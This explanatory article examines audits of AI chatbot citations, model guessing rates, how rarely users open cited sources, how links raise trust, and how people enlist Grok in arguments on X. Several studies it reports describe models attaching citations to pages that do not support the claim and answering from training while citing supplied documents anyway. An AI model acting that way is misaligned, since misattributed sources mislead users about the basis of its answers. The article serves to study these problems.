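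A working link may not support the sentence beside it. Courts have found AI-written filings that attribute invented quotations to real cases, according to UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026). A search for the case name turns up a genuine judgment, so only someone who looks for the quotation in it will discover the problem. Illingworth now rarely sees invented references, but he often sees summaries that go further than a real source, such as by reporting a correlation as a cause. This may be partly because of how models attach citations. *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?* (2026) describes an experiment by van Dort and Heuss, who looked inside a model that answers from retrieved documents. They found that whether the model attached a citation was separable from whether the statement came from the cited passage.

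Finally, there may be too many links to check. In Amani and colleagues' data, ChatGPT's searches returned about 43 links for each prompt, and its answers cited about four. A patient reader could open those four, but a claim that came from one of the other 39 would take much longer to trace. A deep research report may cite dozens of pages, and checking forty of them at two minutes each would take 80 minutes.

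### Do the citations support the answers?

In March 2025 the Tow Center for Digital Journalism at Columbia University tested whether AI search tools could trace a passage to its source. The researchers took ten articles from each of 20 publishers and ran 1,600 queries, giving passages from the articles to eight tools (Plagiarism Today, *AI Search Fails at Citation*, 2025). They asked for each article's headline, publisher, date and web address. *AI search engines are confidently wrong more than half the time* (Nolan, 2025) reports that the tools, which included ChatGPT, Perplexity, Gemini and Grok, were wrong more than 60 percent of the time and rarely indicated uncertainty. The test did not measure how often the links in an ordinary answer support what the answer says.

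The European Broadcasting Union (EBU) and the BBC came closer to that question later in the year. For EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), journalists at 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries assessed more than 3,000 answers that ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity gave to questions about the news in 14 languages. They found a significant problem in 45 percent of the answers. Serious sourcing problems, such as missing or misleading attributions, affected 31 percent, and 20 percent had major inaccuracies. Gemini did much worse than the others, with significant problems in 76 percent of its answers, largely because of poor sourcing. The results were somewhat better than in a BBC study from February 2025, as beSpacific's *Largest Study of Its Kind Shows AI Assistants Misrepresent News Content* notes. The broadcasters have a stake in the results because the assistants compete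 with them for audiences, but they used professional journalists as judges, while most later audits have relied on AI. EBU (2025) was looking for ways to repeat the research on a rolling basis, but it does not appear to have published another round.

Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results, have become more accurate but no easier to check. At the request of the *New York Times*, the AI company Oumi tested them on 4,326 searches, according to Search Engine Land, using SimpleQA, a set of difficult factual questions with known answers. The share of correct answers rose from 85 percent in late 2025 to 91 percent in early 2026, after Google had moved to a newer model. The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds* reported that the share of correct answers not fully supported by the linked sources rose from 37 to 56 percent over the same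 period. In the later round, only 39 percent of answers were both correct and fully supported. The sources supported 67 percent of individual claims.

Oumi used its own model to judge support, and checked that model by hand on a small sample. Google objected that SimpleQA contains errors and does not resemble what people search for. A more serious problem is that Oumi compared each claim only with the passage Google's link pointed to and the page's title and address, so a claim supported only further down the page would have counted as unsupported. A reader who read the whole page would probably find more support than these figures suggest.

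A reader also learns little from finding that an answer's links don't fully support it. In the Oumi figures, about 9 of every 100 answers were wrong and 52 were correct but not fully supported. Even if all 9 wrong answers also lacked full support, they would make up only about 15 percent of the 61 answers that lacked it. Finding such a gap therefore raises the chance of an error from 9 percent to at most about 15 percent, and the reader still has to look elsewhere to find out whether the answer is wrong.

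*Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) audited longer reports that 14 models wrote, with citations, after searching the web. The researchers used software to extract each cited sentence and fetch the linked page. For the 11 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, at least 94 percent of links worked and more than 80 percent led to a page on the right topic, but the page supported the facts in the sentence only 39 to 77 percent of the time. Newer models did not always do better on this last measure. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 77 percent and its successor, Opus 4.6, scored 54 percent.

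Two AI models cited sources less accurately when they searched more. When Onweller and colleagues raised the limit on searches and other tool calls from 2 to 150, the share of citations that supported their claims fell from 79 to 17 percent for GPT-5.4 and from 80 to 58 percent for Opus 4.6. The researchers suggest that a model working with many sources is more likely to mix them up. Nearly all the links still worked and led to relevant pages, so a reader who checked only whether the links worked would have missed the decline.

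These percentages depend heavily on the scoring rules. An AI judge failed a citation if the page contradicted the facts, did not mention them or left the judge uncertain. A citation at the end of a passage also counted as the source for every uncited sentence before it, including sentences the model may have written from its training. The sample may also be smaller than it seems. Onweller and colleagues describe 130 research questions, but the models' reported success rates, such as 83.3 and 96.7 percent, are possible with 30 questions per model but not with 130.

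Some of their questions came from DeepResearch Bench, a set of 100 research tasks whose creators also measured whether linked pages supported the claims. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) reports that this earlier work got much higher figures, from 78 percent for OpenAI's Deep Research to 94 percent for Claude with search. It also reports that the best system reached only 65 percent for citation quality on another benchmark, built from tasks that people had given to Perplexity. These studies tested different models and defined a supported claim differently, so a reader who sees only the headline percentage cannot tell how much each difference affected the results.

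AI judges also make mistakes. *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?* (2026) compared eight of them with reference labels. They scored between 0.65 and 0.75 at judging whether a page supported a claim, on a scale where 1 means no missed cases and no false alarms. The test was deliberately hard, so judges may do better on ordinary reports. *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* (2026) corrects an automated audit by the same researchers, who had reported that 17 percent of the citations in 50 survey papers could not be traced. The result did not hold when they checked again.

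Despite these problems, the audits consistently show that links from systems that search the web are now mostly real and that answers to short factual questions are usually right. Amani and colleagues classed only 1 to 2 percent of cited addresses as invented. Stanford HAI's *Reading Today's Headlines Through AI* (2026) describes an audit in which six chatbots each answered 2,100 multiple-choice questions about same-day BBC news, in six languages, over two weeks in February. The best, Gemini 3 Flash, got 95.6 percent right. When a chatbot found the right article, it almost always extracted the right answer.

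Support for individual claims has improved much less, if at all. *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?* summarises a 2025 study by Wu and colleagues, which found that about 30 percent of statements from GPT-4o with web search lacked support in the sources they cited. Oumi's figure for Google in 2026 was about a third. *DS@GT ARC at LongEval* (2026) found that GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, given scientific documents to cite, answered mostly from their training and cited the documents anyway. Studies of medical journals, by comparison, found that about a sixth of quotations were wrong, though they judged only statements that had a reference attached. The AI audits did not cover the newer models that companies have since released.

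### How often models guess

An answer is riskier if the model answers even when it lacks the information. The benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis measures this with a test of recall in subjects such as law, health and software engineering. Its *AA-Omniscience v1.1* reports a "hallucination rate", which is the share of questions a model answered wrongly, rather than partially or not at all, out of all those it did not answer correctly. If a model gets 60 questions right out of 100, gets 10 wrong and declines to answer the other 30, its rate is 10 out of 40, or 25 percent.

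In autumn 2026 the rate was 4 percent for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, 11 percent for Gemini 4 Carbon and 51 percent for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Artificial Analysis (2026) presented the GPT-6 Astra figure as a large improvement on the 92 percent of GPT-5.6 Sol. So when one of these models lacks an answer, it may almost always indicate that or may guess half the time, depending on which one the user opened.

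The model that gets the most answers right is not necessarily the one whose answers deserve the most trust. Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest share of correct answers, 68 percent. The firm also publishes a net score, the percentage right minus the percentage wrong. Fable's was 46, so it must have got about 22 percent wrong. Gemini 4 Carbon's was 54, which together with its rate of 11 percent means it got about 59 percent right and 5 percent wrong. Leaving partial answers aside, about 24 percent of the answers Fable gave were wrong, against 7 percent of Carbon's. These are hard questions, and a chatbot that can search would do better on many of them. But someone who reads "I asked an AI" in a comment thread usually doesn't know which model the writer used or how accurate it is.

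### When checking pays

Suppose a reader thinks an answer has probability *p* of being wrong, relying on a wrong answer would waste *L* minutes, and checking takes *c* minutes. Without checking, the reader can expect to lose an average of *p* × *L* minutes. If a check would catch any error, it is worth doing when *p* × *L* is greater than *c*.

Suppose an error would mean redoing an hour of work, and the reader thinks one answer in ten is wrong. The expected loss is 0.10 × 60, or 6 minutes, so a check is worth making if it takes 2 minutes but not if it takes 15. If only one answer in fifty is wrong, the expected loss falls to 1.2 minutes and neither check is worth making. Illingworth estimates that opening a source and checking a figure takes about two minutes, and that reading around it takes perhaps ten. At one error in ten, then, it is worth looking up the figure but not reading the surrounding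 pages, which would reveal whether the answer gave a misleading summary of a real study.

All the obstacles described above raise *c*, while better models lower *p*, and both give a reader good reason to check less. Illingworth writes of his own experience that "the trouble with fewer mistakes is that we stop looking for them". This need not be laziness, because a reader who stops making 2-minute checks when the error rate falls to one in fifty saves time on average, even after counting the time lost to the occasional mistake.

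More errors can get through when a model improves and readers stop checking its answers. Suppose 100 of 1,000 answers are wrong, and a reader spends two minutes checking each answer. If the checks always work, the reader catches all 100 errors. With a better model, only 20 answers are wrong, but the reader no longer checks, so all 20 errors get through. The reader still saves time, losing about 1,200 minutes to errors, or an hour per error, instead of spending 2,000 minutes on checks. But anyone who relies on what the reader passes on now receives 20 false claims instead of none.

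Better models can also make checking faster, which would work in the other direction. *Verifiable by Construction* (2026) tested how often models backed medical claims with word-for-word quotations that software could find in the source. GPT-4.1 mini placed such a quotation directly beside 34 percent of its claims, compared with 99 percent for GPT-5 mini, 98 percent for Claude Opus 5, and 100 percent for Gemini 3.8 Flash. A reader still has to decide whether the quotation supports the claim, but no longer has to search for the passage. If that takes 20 seconds, checking is worthwhile even at one error in fifty, since the expected loss from not checking is 1.2 minutes, more than three times as long. Most chatbot answers do not include such quotations, although Illingworth recommends a prompt that asks for them.

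The calculation depends on the reader's own estimate of the chance of error, which may be badly wrong. A precise figure such as 27 percent makes a sentence look as if someone has checked it. An average error rate can also mislead, because errors cluster. In the Stanford audit, every chatbot did worst in Hindi, where average accuracy was 79 percent, against 89 to 91 percent for the other languages. The researchers also added a false detail to some of the questions about American and Canadian news. On these, GPT-5's accuracy fell to 19 percent and Grok 4's to 70 percent. Anyone whose question contains a mistaken belief is much more likely to get a wrong answer than the headline figures suggest, and has no reason to suspect it.

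Checks don't catch every error. One chatbot in the Stanford audit was asked what share of the world's merchant sailors are Indian. BBC Hindi had reported 7 percent, but the chatbot answered 10 percent, relying on an English-language industry site that gave 10 to 12 percent. A reader who opened that page would have found support for the answer. If a check catches only half of all errors, its benefit is halved. When a mistake wastes an hour, a 2-minute check of this kind saves time on average only if the error rate is above about 7 percent.

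Checking an answer can have benefits beyond preventing an error. The reader learns something about how reliable the system is on that kind of question, which helps in judging the next answer. A person who never checks can't notice that the error rate has changed. Checking has also led Illingworth to sources he had never read.

Above all, *L* includes only the reader's own loss. Suppose a wrong figure would cause the writer in the speed-limit thread five minutes' embarrassment and waste a minute for each of the 300 people who read it. With an error rate of one in fifty, the writer's expected loss is six seconds, so a 2-minute check isn't worthwhile for the writer alone. The expected loss for everyone combined is just over six minutes, so the check is well worth making. If the writer skips it and all the readers check for themselves, they will spend ten hours in total.

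## Do people open the sources behind AI answers?

Few people who read an AI answer open the links that come with it. The best-known evidence is Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links*, which uses the March 2025 browsing records of 900 American adults who agreed to share them. They made 68,879 different Google searches, 18 percent of which produced an AI summary. On pages with a summary, they clicked a link inside it in 1 percent of visits and an ordinary search result in 8 percent. On pages without one, they clicked an ordinary result in 15 percent. They stopped browsing after 26 percent of visits to pages with a summary and 16 percent of visits to pages without one.

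Pew had to infer the clicks. In April it reran each search, saved the results page, and counted a click when the next address the person had visited in March matched a link on that page. It saved at most three links from each summary, so anyone who opened a fourth source was counted as having left for another site. Google may also have shown some people a different summary in March, or none. The true rate is therefore probably a little above 1 percent. But the same method found eight times as many clicks on the ordinary results of the same pages, so it could detect clicks.

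### Searches with and without a summary

The difference between the 15 and 8 percent click rates may not be entirely due to the summaries, because Google decides which searches get one. In Pew's data, 60 percent of searches that began with a question word produced a summary, compared with 8 percent of searches of one or two words. Someone who types "how many feet in a mile" wants a number, and would click less often than someone who types a bank's name to find its website, even if Google had never introduced summaries.

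For this reason, the Pew researchers make no causal claim. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues, 2026) does, however, test whether the difference remains after controlling for the length of each query, whether it began with a question word, whether it contained both a noun and a verb, and how readily each person clicked in general. For queries that were neither questions nor sentences, the odds of clicking a result were still roughly half as high when a summary appeared, though the gap narrowed as queries got longer. The query controls capture form but not purpose, and two people can type similar words for different reasons.

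Agarwal and Sen (2026), in *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*, avoided the problem by randomly assigning who saw the summaries. They recruited 1,065 Americans in January 2026 and had them install a Chrome extension for two weeks. For one group, the extension removed every AI summary and moved the other results up. Over 95 percent of participants noticed no change or were unsure. On searches that triggered a summary, people who could see it made 0.38 clicks to outside websites per search, compared with 0.61 for people whose summaries were hidden. Of these searches, 72 percent led to no outside click when the summary was visible, compared with 54 percent when it was hidden. On searches that triggered no summary, the two groups behaved almost identically, as expected.

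The outside clicks included clicks on links in the summaries, but those links did little to make up for the lost visits. In a later article for ProMarket, Agarwal and Sen put the overall reduction at 39.8 percent and report that links inside summaries attracted about 8 percent of all clicks. If that share is for pages with summaries, it comes to about three clicks per hundred searches.

The experiment also gives some idea of how far Pew's comparison could mislead. When the extension hid the summaries, searches that would have triggered one led to about as many outside clicks (0.61) as other searches by the same people (0.66). But Google showed summaries on about 42 percent of the participants' searches in early 2026, compared with 18 percent in Pew's data from March 2025, so the searches that triggered summaries in Pew's data may have been less typical.

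When no summary appeared, Agarwal and Sen's participants clicked through to an outside site in about half of searches, compared with 15 percent of visits in Pew's study. Pew counted repeated loads of the same results page separately and looked only at the next address visited, while Agarwal and Sen recorded clicks directly, on desktop computers, and included only people who browsed a good deal. Because of these differences, comparing click rates within either study is much safer than comparing them between the two.

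Fewer clicks do not necessarily mean less checking. Before AI summaries, a person who wanted to know how many people had died on a city's roads usually had to open a page to find out. They then confirmed that the page existed and contained the figure, and could see who had published it. Few people would have called this checking, because they were only looking for the answer. Now that a summary gives them the figure, they have to open the page separately to confirm it. The experiment shows that many people don't, but it can't show how carefully they would have looked at the page if they had. They also did not seem to miss the page, since the two groups gave similar ratings to the quality of their results and to how easily they had found information.

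### Links in chatbots

*AI Search as an Information Intermediary* (Shi, Gu and Zhu, 2026) uses browsing records from October 2024 to July 2025 for a panel of American households with desktop computers. In these records, 5.4 percent of 409,133 ChatGPT sessions led to at least one visit to an outside website, compared with 31.1 percent of Google queries. Of the households that used ChatGPT, 74.4 percent had no recorded visit to an outside website from it during those ten months.

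A session is a whole conversation, which can contain many questions, so the rate per answer is probably below 5.4 percent. But many sessions had no links to open, because people also ask ChatGPT to draft emails and fix code, and it answers some factual questions without searching the web. Shi and colleagues could not see the prompts or the replies, so they could not calculate how often people opened a link when there was one. That rate must be higher than the rate for all answers, but these records don't show by how much.

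The data also covered what else people browsed within fifteen minutes of a session. ChatGPT users followed links most often when they were also visiting websites for software developers (13.6 percent of sessions) or academic research (12.9 percent). The rate was among the lowest when they were also visiting reference sites. Programmers and researchers often need the source itself, to read documentation or cite it, so they may open it even when they don't doubt the answer.

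The visits were also concentrated in a small number of sessions. The records contain 168,111 visits from ChatGPT to outside websites, but only about 22,000 sessions, or 5.4 percent, included one. If all the visits came from those sessions, each session averaged between seven and eight, compared with fewer than two for each Google query that led to a visit.

Students in one study rarely opened references even when asked to evaluate the accuracy of AI answers, so low stakes may not fully explain why people leave links unopened. In *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, Ouyang and Narechania (2026) asked 12 undergraduates to put questions to nine AI systems and evaluate each answer's accuracy, without mentioning the references. Hovering and clicking rates for references were below 25 percent on every system. ChatGPT had the highest rates, about 22 percent for hovering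 and 12 percent for clicking. The students were still satisfied, with average scores mostly above 4 out of 5, even for systems whose references the researchers had rated poorly.

A study of twelve students can't establish how often other people open sources, and the researchers studied versions of the systems from July 2025. Some of the questions, such as why leaves change colour in the fall, were also easy to judge without help. Still, the students were asked to judge accuracy, and most of the time they did so from the answer alone.

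### What people say they do

Surveys produce much higher figures. For the Reuters Institute's *Generative AI and news report 2025*, the polling company YouGov questioned about 2,000 people in each of six countries in June and July 2025. Among those who had seen AI answers in their search results, 33 percent said they always or often clicked the links, 37 percent said sometimes, and 28 percent said rarely or never.

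Pew counted visits and the survey counted people, which explains part of the gap but can't explain most of it. Suppose "always or often" means only half the time and everyone else never clicks. If all respondents searched equally often, they would still open a link in about one summary in six, while Pew found one in a hundred. Frequent searchers may click less than others, which would lower the rate per visit. Some respondents may also have been thinking of the ordinary results below the summary. Memory probably matters too, since people recall an evening spent reading about a diagnosis more easily than fifty searches for opening hours. Many respondents said they verified AI answers on health or politics in particular.

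Another likely reason for the gap is that people give the answer that sounds responsible, a kind of bias the Reuters Institute warns of in its surveys. This bias is still useful evidence about verification norms, because people have little reason to exaggerate how often they open sources unless they believe they ought to, or that others think so. To the extent that it explains the gap, it suggests that the expectation survives among people who don't meet it.

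In a 2026 British survey, 26 percent of ChatGPT users said they would click at least one media link in an answer. The figure was 34 percent for a Google search with an AI summary and 37 percent for AI Mode, Google's conversational search. Reeves (2026) reports these results in *Unreliable AI answers are ‘good enough’ for most users of platforms*. The polling company Ipsos ran the survey for the Association of Online Publishers, whose members have an interest in visits to their sites. In the article's subheading, the first result becomes one in four ChatGPT users who "say they click through to links", but people were describing what they would do, and the question concerned links to media. Someone who would open a government report but not a newspaper article might well have answered no.

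The same survey found no simple relationship between trust and clicking. About a third of users saw no need to click through if they completely distrusted the source, and about a third saw no need if they completely trusted it. Presumably, people have already decided to reject the answer in the first case and to accept it in the second. A visit would be most useful to people who are still undecided.

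In the Reuters Institute's annual survey of news audiences, only about 4 percent of respondents across 27 markets said they always or often clicked through from chatbots to news sources, compared with 19 percent from search engines and 17 percent from social media. The researcher Amy Ross Arguedas explains in the institute's *Our podcast* (2026) that the chatbot figure is low largely because few people use chatbots for news, about 10 percent in a given week. Among those who do, according to Press Gazette, 42 percent claimed to click through always or often, ranging from 26 percent in Denmark to 56 percent in South Korea. The two figures are consistent, since 42 percent of 10 percent is about 4 percent, and the lower one doesn't show that chatbot users are less careful than anyone else.

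Chatbot users who follow the news are unusually interested in it, so later users may not share their habits. About a third of them also said they used chatbots to help evaluate news sources, for instance by asking how reliable a publication is. A log of clicks would not record this kind of checking.

### What links do to trust

Links can make an answer more convincing even if nobody opens them. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) tested this with 303 participants in March 2024. Each participant asked GPT-4 ten questions of their own, received answers of up to three sentences, and rated their trust in each answer from 1 to 10. Some participants saw no citations, and others saw one or five numbered links. For about half of those who saw links, the researchers took the links from a web search on the answer. For the rest, they took them at random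 from other participants' questions, so an answer about the moon could cite a page about taxes.

Answers without citations received an average trust rating of 7.73, compared with 8.10 for answers with one citation and 8.17 for answers with five. The difference between one and five citations is too small to mean anything. After the researchers adjusted for age, education and other personal characteristics, valid citations raised trust by 0.39 points. Random citations scored 0.27 points lower than valid ones, but still about 0.13 points higher than no citations.

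Ding and colleagues conclude that citations increase trust even when they are random. Trust was 0.13 higher with random citations, but that gain is small given standard errors (the uncertainty in the estimates) of about 0.09. The analysis also treats ten ratings by one person as if they came from ten people, which makes the estimates look more precise than they are. The evidence that valid citations raise trust is considerably stronger.

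Participants could see where a link led only by moving the mouse over its number. The researchers counted this as checking, and participants did it for 193 of the 1,976 answers with citations, or 9.77 percent. As with Wikipedia's footnotes, hovering over the number doesn't show whether the page supports the answer, so 9.77 percent is a generous estimate of how often people checked for support.

The low rate also makes it hard to explain why random citations earned less trust than valid ones. Participants could tell that a link was random only by moving the mouse over it. If they checked one answer in ten, their ratings of those answers would have had to fall by more than two and a half points to lower the average by 0.27. But the answers with random citations that people checked still averaged 7.55, and people who discovered a random link did not rate later answers noticeably lower. The two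 groups contained only 87 and 110 people, and those in one group may simply have rated more generously.

Participants gave lower ratings to answers whose citations they checked. Ding and colleagues had predicted this from the philosopher Annette Baier's idea that trust is the opposite of monitoring. A customer who trusts a mechanic, for example, doesn't watch the repair. But the researchers did not assign anyone to check, so the result is a correlation and doesn't show that getting people to check would make them trust AI less. Doubt may have led people to check, a strange web address may have led them to doubt, or a poor answer may have caused both the doubt and the checking.

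*Human Trust in AI Search* (Li and Aral, 2025) reports a much larger experiment, run in March and April 2024 with 4,927 participants chosen to resemble the American adult population. Participants read answers that Google's AI had written to nine queries, on subjects such as gun control, inflation and vaccines. They rated each answer on seven-point scales for qualities such as accuracy and completeness, and Li and Aral averaged these ratings into a trust score. One group saw the AI answers without links, and another saw them with links to references. A third group saw the same text formatted as an ordinary search result and were told that AI had not created it.

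Adding links raised trust by 0.09 points. To test whether the links had to work and be relevant, Li and Aral replaced one link in some answers with a dead address or an irrelevant page. Trust was 0.02 points lower for these answers, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The result was the same when they analyzed dead and irrelevant links separately. Even in the first answer participants saw, where they spent the most time, a bad link made no detectable difference to their trust.

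This is good evidence that people rarely notice one bad link in an answer. It gives less support to the paper's broader claim that links raise trust even when they are incorrect or hallucinated, because Li and Aral left the other links in each answer unchanged. A reader who tried two good links and skipped the bad one would have been reassured, with some justification. To test the broader claim, researchers would have to show people answers with only bad links.

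Participants trusted the text slightly less, by 0.04 points, when they believed AI had written it. This was the only main result that did not hold up when Li and Aral tested significance by a second method. The effect on sharing was clearer, with participants 0.14 points less willing to share the AI version with a friend. But the AI answers in this comparison had no links, unlike those Google normally shows. Adding links raised willingness to share by 0.12 points and trust by more than 0.04, so the disadvantage of AI authorship may largely disappear in ordinary use.

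Both experiments took place when cited AI answers were still a novelty, before OpenAI added search to ChatGPT in October 2024. *Search Arena* (2025) provides somewhat newer evidence from users who voted between answers from AI systems that search the web. They tended to prefer answers with more citations. Irrelevant citations counted almost as much in an answer's favour as supporting ones, with coefficients of 0.27 and 0.29 in the statistical model. Citations that contradicted the claim had no significant effect. The votes don't show whether users believed the answers, but they could still do damage if a company trained its models on them. The training would reward a model for adding links, with hardly any extra reward for links that supported what it wrote.

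### Designs that make checking easier

How a system presents its sources affects how often people look at them. In Ding and colleagues' experiment, 58 percent of participants who saw five links per answer hovered over at least one during the session, compared with 25 percent of those who saw one link, though five links are also easier to hover over by accident. Li and Aral's participants spent about six seconds longer on each page when the answer had links, and clicked slightly more. That count included every click on the page, even those on the rating scales, so it doesn't measure how many people opened a source.

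Warnings had a different effect. Li and Aral showed another group answers with orange highlighting on doubtful statements, and told them that Google had found conflicting evidence or no evidence. Some of these answers also had green highlighting on well-supported statements. Trust fell by 0.16 points on average, and by much more when only the orange was visible. But these participants spent five seconds less on each page than people who saw plain answers, and clicked less. They seem to have accepted the warnings instead of checking the statements themselves. If the highlighting is accurate, this saves them work. If it misses an error, they may be less likely to find it than if they had seen no highlighting.

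The students in Ouyang and Narechania's study hovered over references more often than they clicked on them, which suggests that people will look at a preview when they won't open a page. A preview containing the relevant passage could let them check whether the source supports the claim without opening it. *Attribution Gradients* (2025) describes an interface like this. Instead of giving readers only a number that links to a whole document, it lets them unfold excerpts of the evidence for a statement and jump to the matching passage, which it highlights in the source. If that passage relies on another work, they can follow the evidence there too. This would help with the secondary quotations found in medical journals.

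Such a design makes checking easier, but a reader who feels sure that the answer is right still has no reason to check. When Twitter showed a question to users who were about to repost an article they hadn't opened, more of them opened it, even though the article was no quicker to read. A chatbot could ask a similar question when a user is about to copy an answer into a comment thread.

### Has checking declined?

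No click rate from before AI answers existed is directly comparable to the rates for AI answers. Wikipedia's readers opened a reference in about 0.3 percent of page views in 2019, so 1 percent is not low by that standard. The comparison is loose, though, because the typical AI summary in Pew's study was 67 words long and cited at least three sources, while a Wikipedia article can run to thousands of words that many editors have already examined. Ordinary search results are no better as a baseline, because people opened them to get an answer, not to check one they already had.

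Shi and colleagues found that the share of ChatGPT sessions leading to an outside website rose from about 2.6 percent to a peak near 6.7 percent between October 2024 and July 2025. In the same months, OpenAI extended ChatGPT's search feature from paying subscribers to everyone, so more answers came with links. That alone could have produced the rise, even if people became less inclined to open any given link. The Reuters Institute's surveys can't show whether people's inclination changed, because the institute asked about AI answers in search results in 2025 and about chatbots used for news in 2026.

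The Ipsos survey weakly suggests that habit reduces checking. About a quarter of people who used Google's AI Mode once a month ended their search there, compared with almost 40 percent of daily users. Reeves concludes that "familiarity breeds complacency". That may be true, but people who find the answers sufficient also have more reason to come back every day. Researchers would need to follow the same users as they gained experience to tell the two explanations apart.

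Shi and colleagues followed households as they took up ChatGPT, but measured how often they searched the web, not whether they checked answers. Compared with households that had not yet started, new regular users made more searches on Google, Bing and Yahoo for about the first four weeks. By weeks 20 to 30, their searches had fallen by about 39 percent of their earlier average. Some of the early searches may have been checks, since a person who doubts ChatGPT's figure for road deaths can search Google without opening the link ChatGPT gave. If so, the later decline would mean that people came to rely on ChatGPT without checking its answers elsewhere. But a household might also take up ChatGPT at the start of a job hunt, search heavily for a month, and stop once somebody has found work. The records contain no prompts, so researchers can't tell from them which searches were meant to check an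 answer.

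## What happens when someone cites an AI in a public argument?

On the social network X, people can consult an AI without leaving the argument. Since March 2025, a reader who types "@grok is this true?" under a post can get a public reply within minutes from Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI. If the speed-limit thread were on X, the opponent could ask Grok about the road deaths, and everyone else in the thread could read the answer and object to it. Because these exchanges are public, researchers have studied them much more closely than the AI answers people paste into arguments elsewhere.

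Bobek, Demirel and Pröllochs (2026), in *Asking Grok*, analysed 169,137 requests to Grok and its replies from March 7 to May 28, 2025. Most of the requests (79.8 percent) were made in reply to an existing post. The largest group, 36.6 percent, asked for information. Another 17.8 percent asked Grok to verify a claim, and 12.5 percent challenged a view or looked for arguments to support one. A language model sorted the requests by purpose, and its labels agreed only moderately well with those of human assistants, so the shares for each purpose are approximate.

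Few people saw Grok's replies, and the main audience for a reply was often the person who had asked for it. The median reply had 44 views and no likes, reposts or replies. Half of the requests came more than five hours after the thread began, when most of its readers had probably moved on.

Bobek and colleagues also found that 76.8 percent of users asked Grok only once, and concluded that many people try it but few use it intensively. The figure probably overstates the share of one-time users, because they had only a sample of requests. Figures reported by Indicator, a publication about online deception, imply roughly 18 million exchanges with Grok and its rival Perplexity on X between March and September 2025. If the sample caught only a few percent of requests, a user in it who had asked ten times would still usually appear just once. Debate made up 18.6 percent of requests from users who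 appeared more than once, compared with 10.3 percent for the others, and these repeat users asked for verification less often.

### Ten roles for a chatbot

In *Grok in the Wild*, Mei, Wolfe and colleagues (2026) studied what people wanted from Grok. They read 1,002 conversations closely, defined ten roles that users gave it, and had a language model assign one role to each of 41,735 exchanges from August to November 2025.

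| Role | What users do | Share of exchanges |
|---|---|---|
| Oracle | Ask for facts, explanations or translations | 34.6% |
| Advocate | Ask Grok to support their side of an argument | 19.4% |
| Adversary | Argue with Grok when it disagrees with them | 12.2% |
| Truth arbiter | Ask Grok to decide whether a disputed claim is true | 11.2% |
| Creative partner | Write stories or play games with it | 7.4% |
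| Platform guardian | Praise it for correcting falsehoods, or ask it to rebuke someone | 5.3% |
| Stooge | Deride it as a mouthpiece for Musk or the mainstream media | 5.0% |
| Platform insider | Ask about X's rules, trends or users | 3.0% |
| Research subject | Ask about Grok itself | 1.4% |
| Advisor | Ask for advice or an opinion | 0.6% |

In 42.8 percent of exchanges, Grok's role was advocate, adversary or truth arbiter, all of which involve disputed claims. In these exchanges, people enlisted Grok as an advocate or argued with it almost three times as often as they asked it to judge. Users whose profiles mentioned political identity were especially likely to enlist it. One user kept asking Grok for the names of anti-vaccine campaigners who had died of Covid-19, ten at a time, and used the lists to build an argument. Others quoted something Grok had written earlier instead of asking again.

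Users who want information are hard to distinguish from users who want support for their side of an argument. Someone who asks "is this real?" may already know which answer they want. When Mei and colleagues classified exchanges by hand, they often disagreed about which of the two a user wanted.

Some of the questions have no factual answer. Migliarini, Ercevik and colleagues (2026), in *@GrokSet*, collected more than a million posts from threads involving Grok and found that the most common topics were mainly politics and social controversies. When one user asked which of three Nigerian presidential candidates it would choose on competence, capacity and credibility, Grok gave Peter Obi "a narrow edge". No source could settle that question, although a reader could check what Grok said about each candidate's record.

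### A shield or a weapon?

Correcting a stranger in public invites abuse, and people may use Grok to avoid it. *Using Grok to Avoid Personal Attacks While Correcting Misinformation on X* (Caramancion, 2026) examined 100 replies that corrected false claims about vaccines, climate change, elections, immigrant crime and mass shootings. Users wrote 50 of the corrections themselves, and in the other 50 they asked Grok about the claim or presented its assessment. Within 24 hours, 36 of the self-written corrections had drawn at least one personal attack on the user, while none of the Grok corrections had.

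Caramancion suggests that a user who brings in Grok seems to be relaying an outside assessment rather than making a personal challenge. This would pass responsibility to Grok, since anyone who objects can take it up with Grok.

The gap is too large to be chance, but the two kinds of correction differed in other ways. A self-written correction had to dispute the claim, while a Grok correction could just ask Grok whether the claim was true, which is less provocative. Caramancion also included only corrections that had received at least one reply. Grok replies to most people who tag it, so if its replies counted, which the study's criteria don't rule out, a Grok correction could qualify without a human reply. A self-written correction would normally qualify only if a person had replied, which makes an attack much more likely.

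Some of the hostility may also have moved to Grok, which could still be an improvement for the person making the correction. Mei and colleagues found that users criticised Grok in 7.9 percent of exchanges and also debated with it in 78 percent of those.

Other evidence suggests that people use Grok to attack each other. Bobek and colleagues classed requests such as "Define woke for this idiot" as harassment, though harassment made up only 0.4 percent of the total. For *Fact-check?*, Wack and Warren (2026) collected 47,899 requests from January and February 2026 that contained phrases such as "is this true". They used a language model to judge whether each was sincere, and it classed 24.4 percent as rhetorical or as containing no question. When the researchers looked at some of the requests themselves, they found users tagging Grok to mock the poster. The 24.4 percent is a rough estimate,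 because the model was given only the post and the request, and most requests used the same few words whether or not they were sincere.

A user who tags Grok to embarrass an opponent runs a considerable risk that it will rate the opponent's claim true. Of the posts for which Wack and Warren recovered an answer, Grok rated 37.9 percent false and 40 percent true, and gave a mixed verdict on most of the rest. The public seems to know this, since the median respondent in a survey of 1,000 American adults guessed that Grok confirms about half of the claims people ask it to check.

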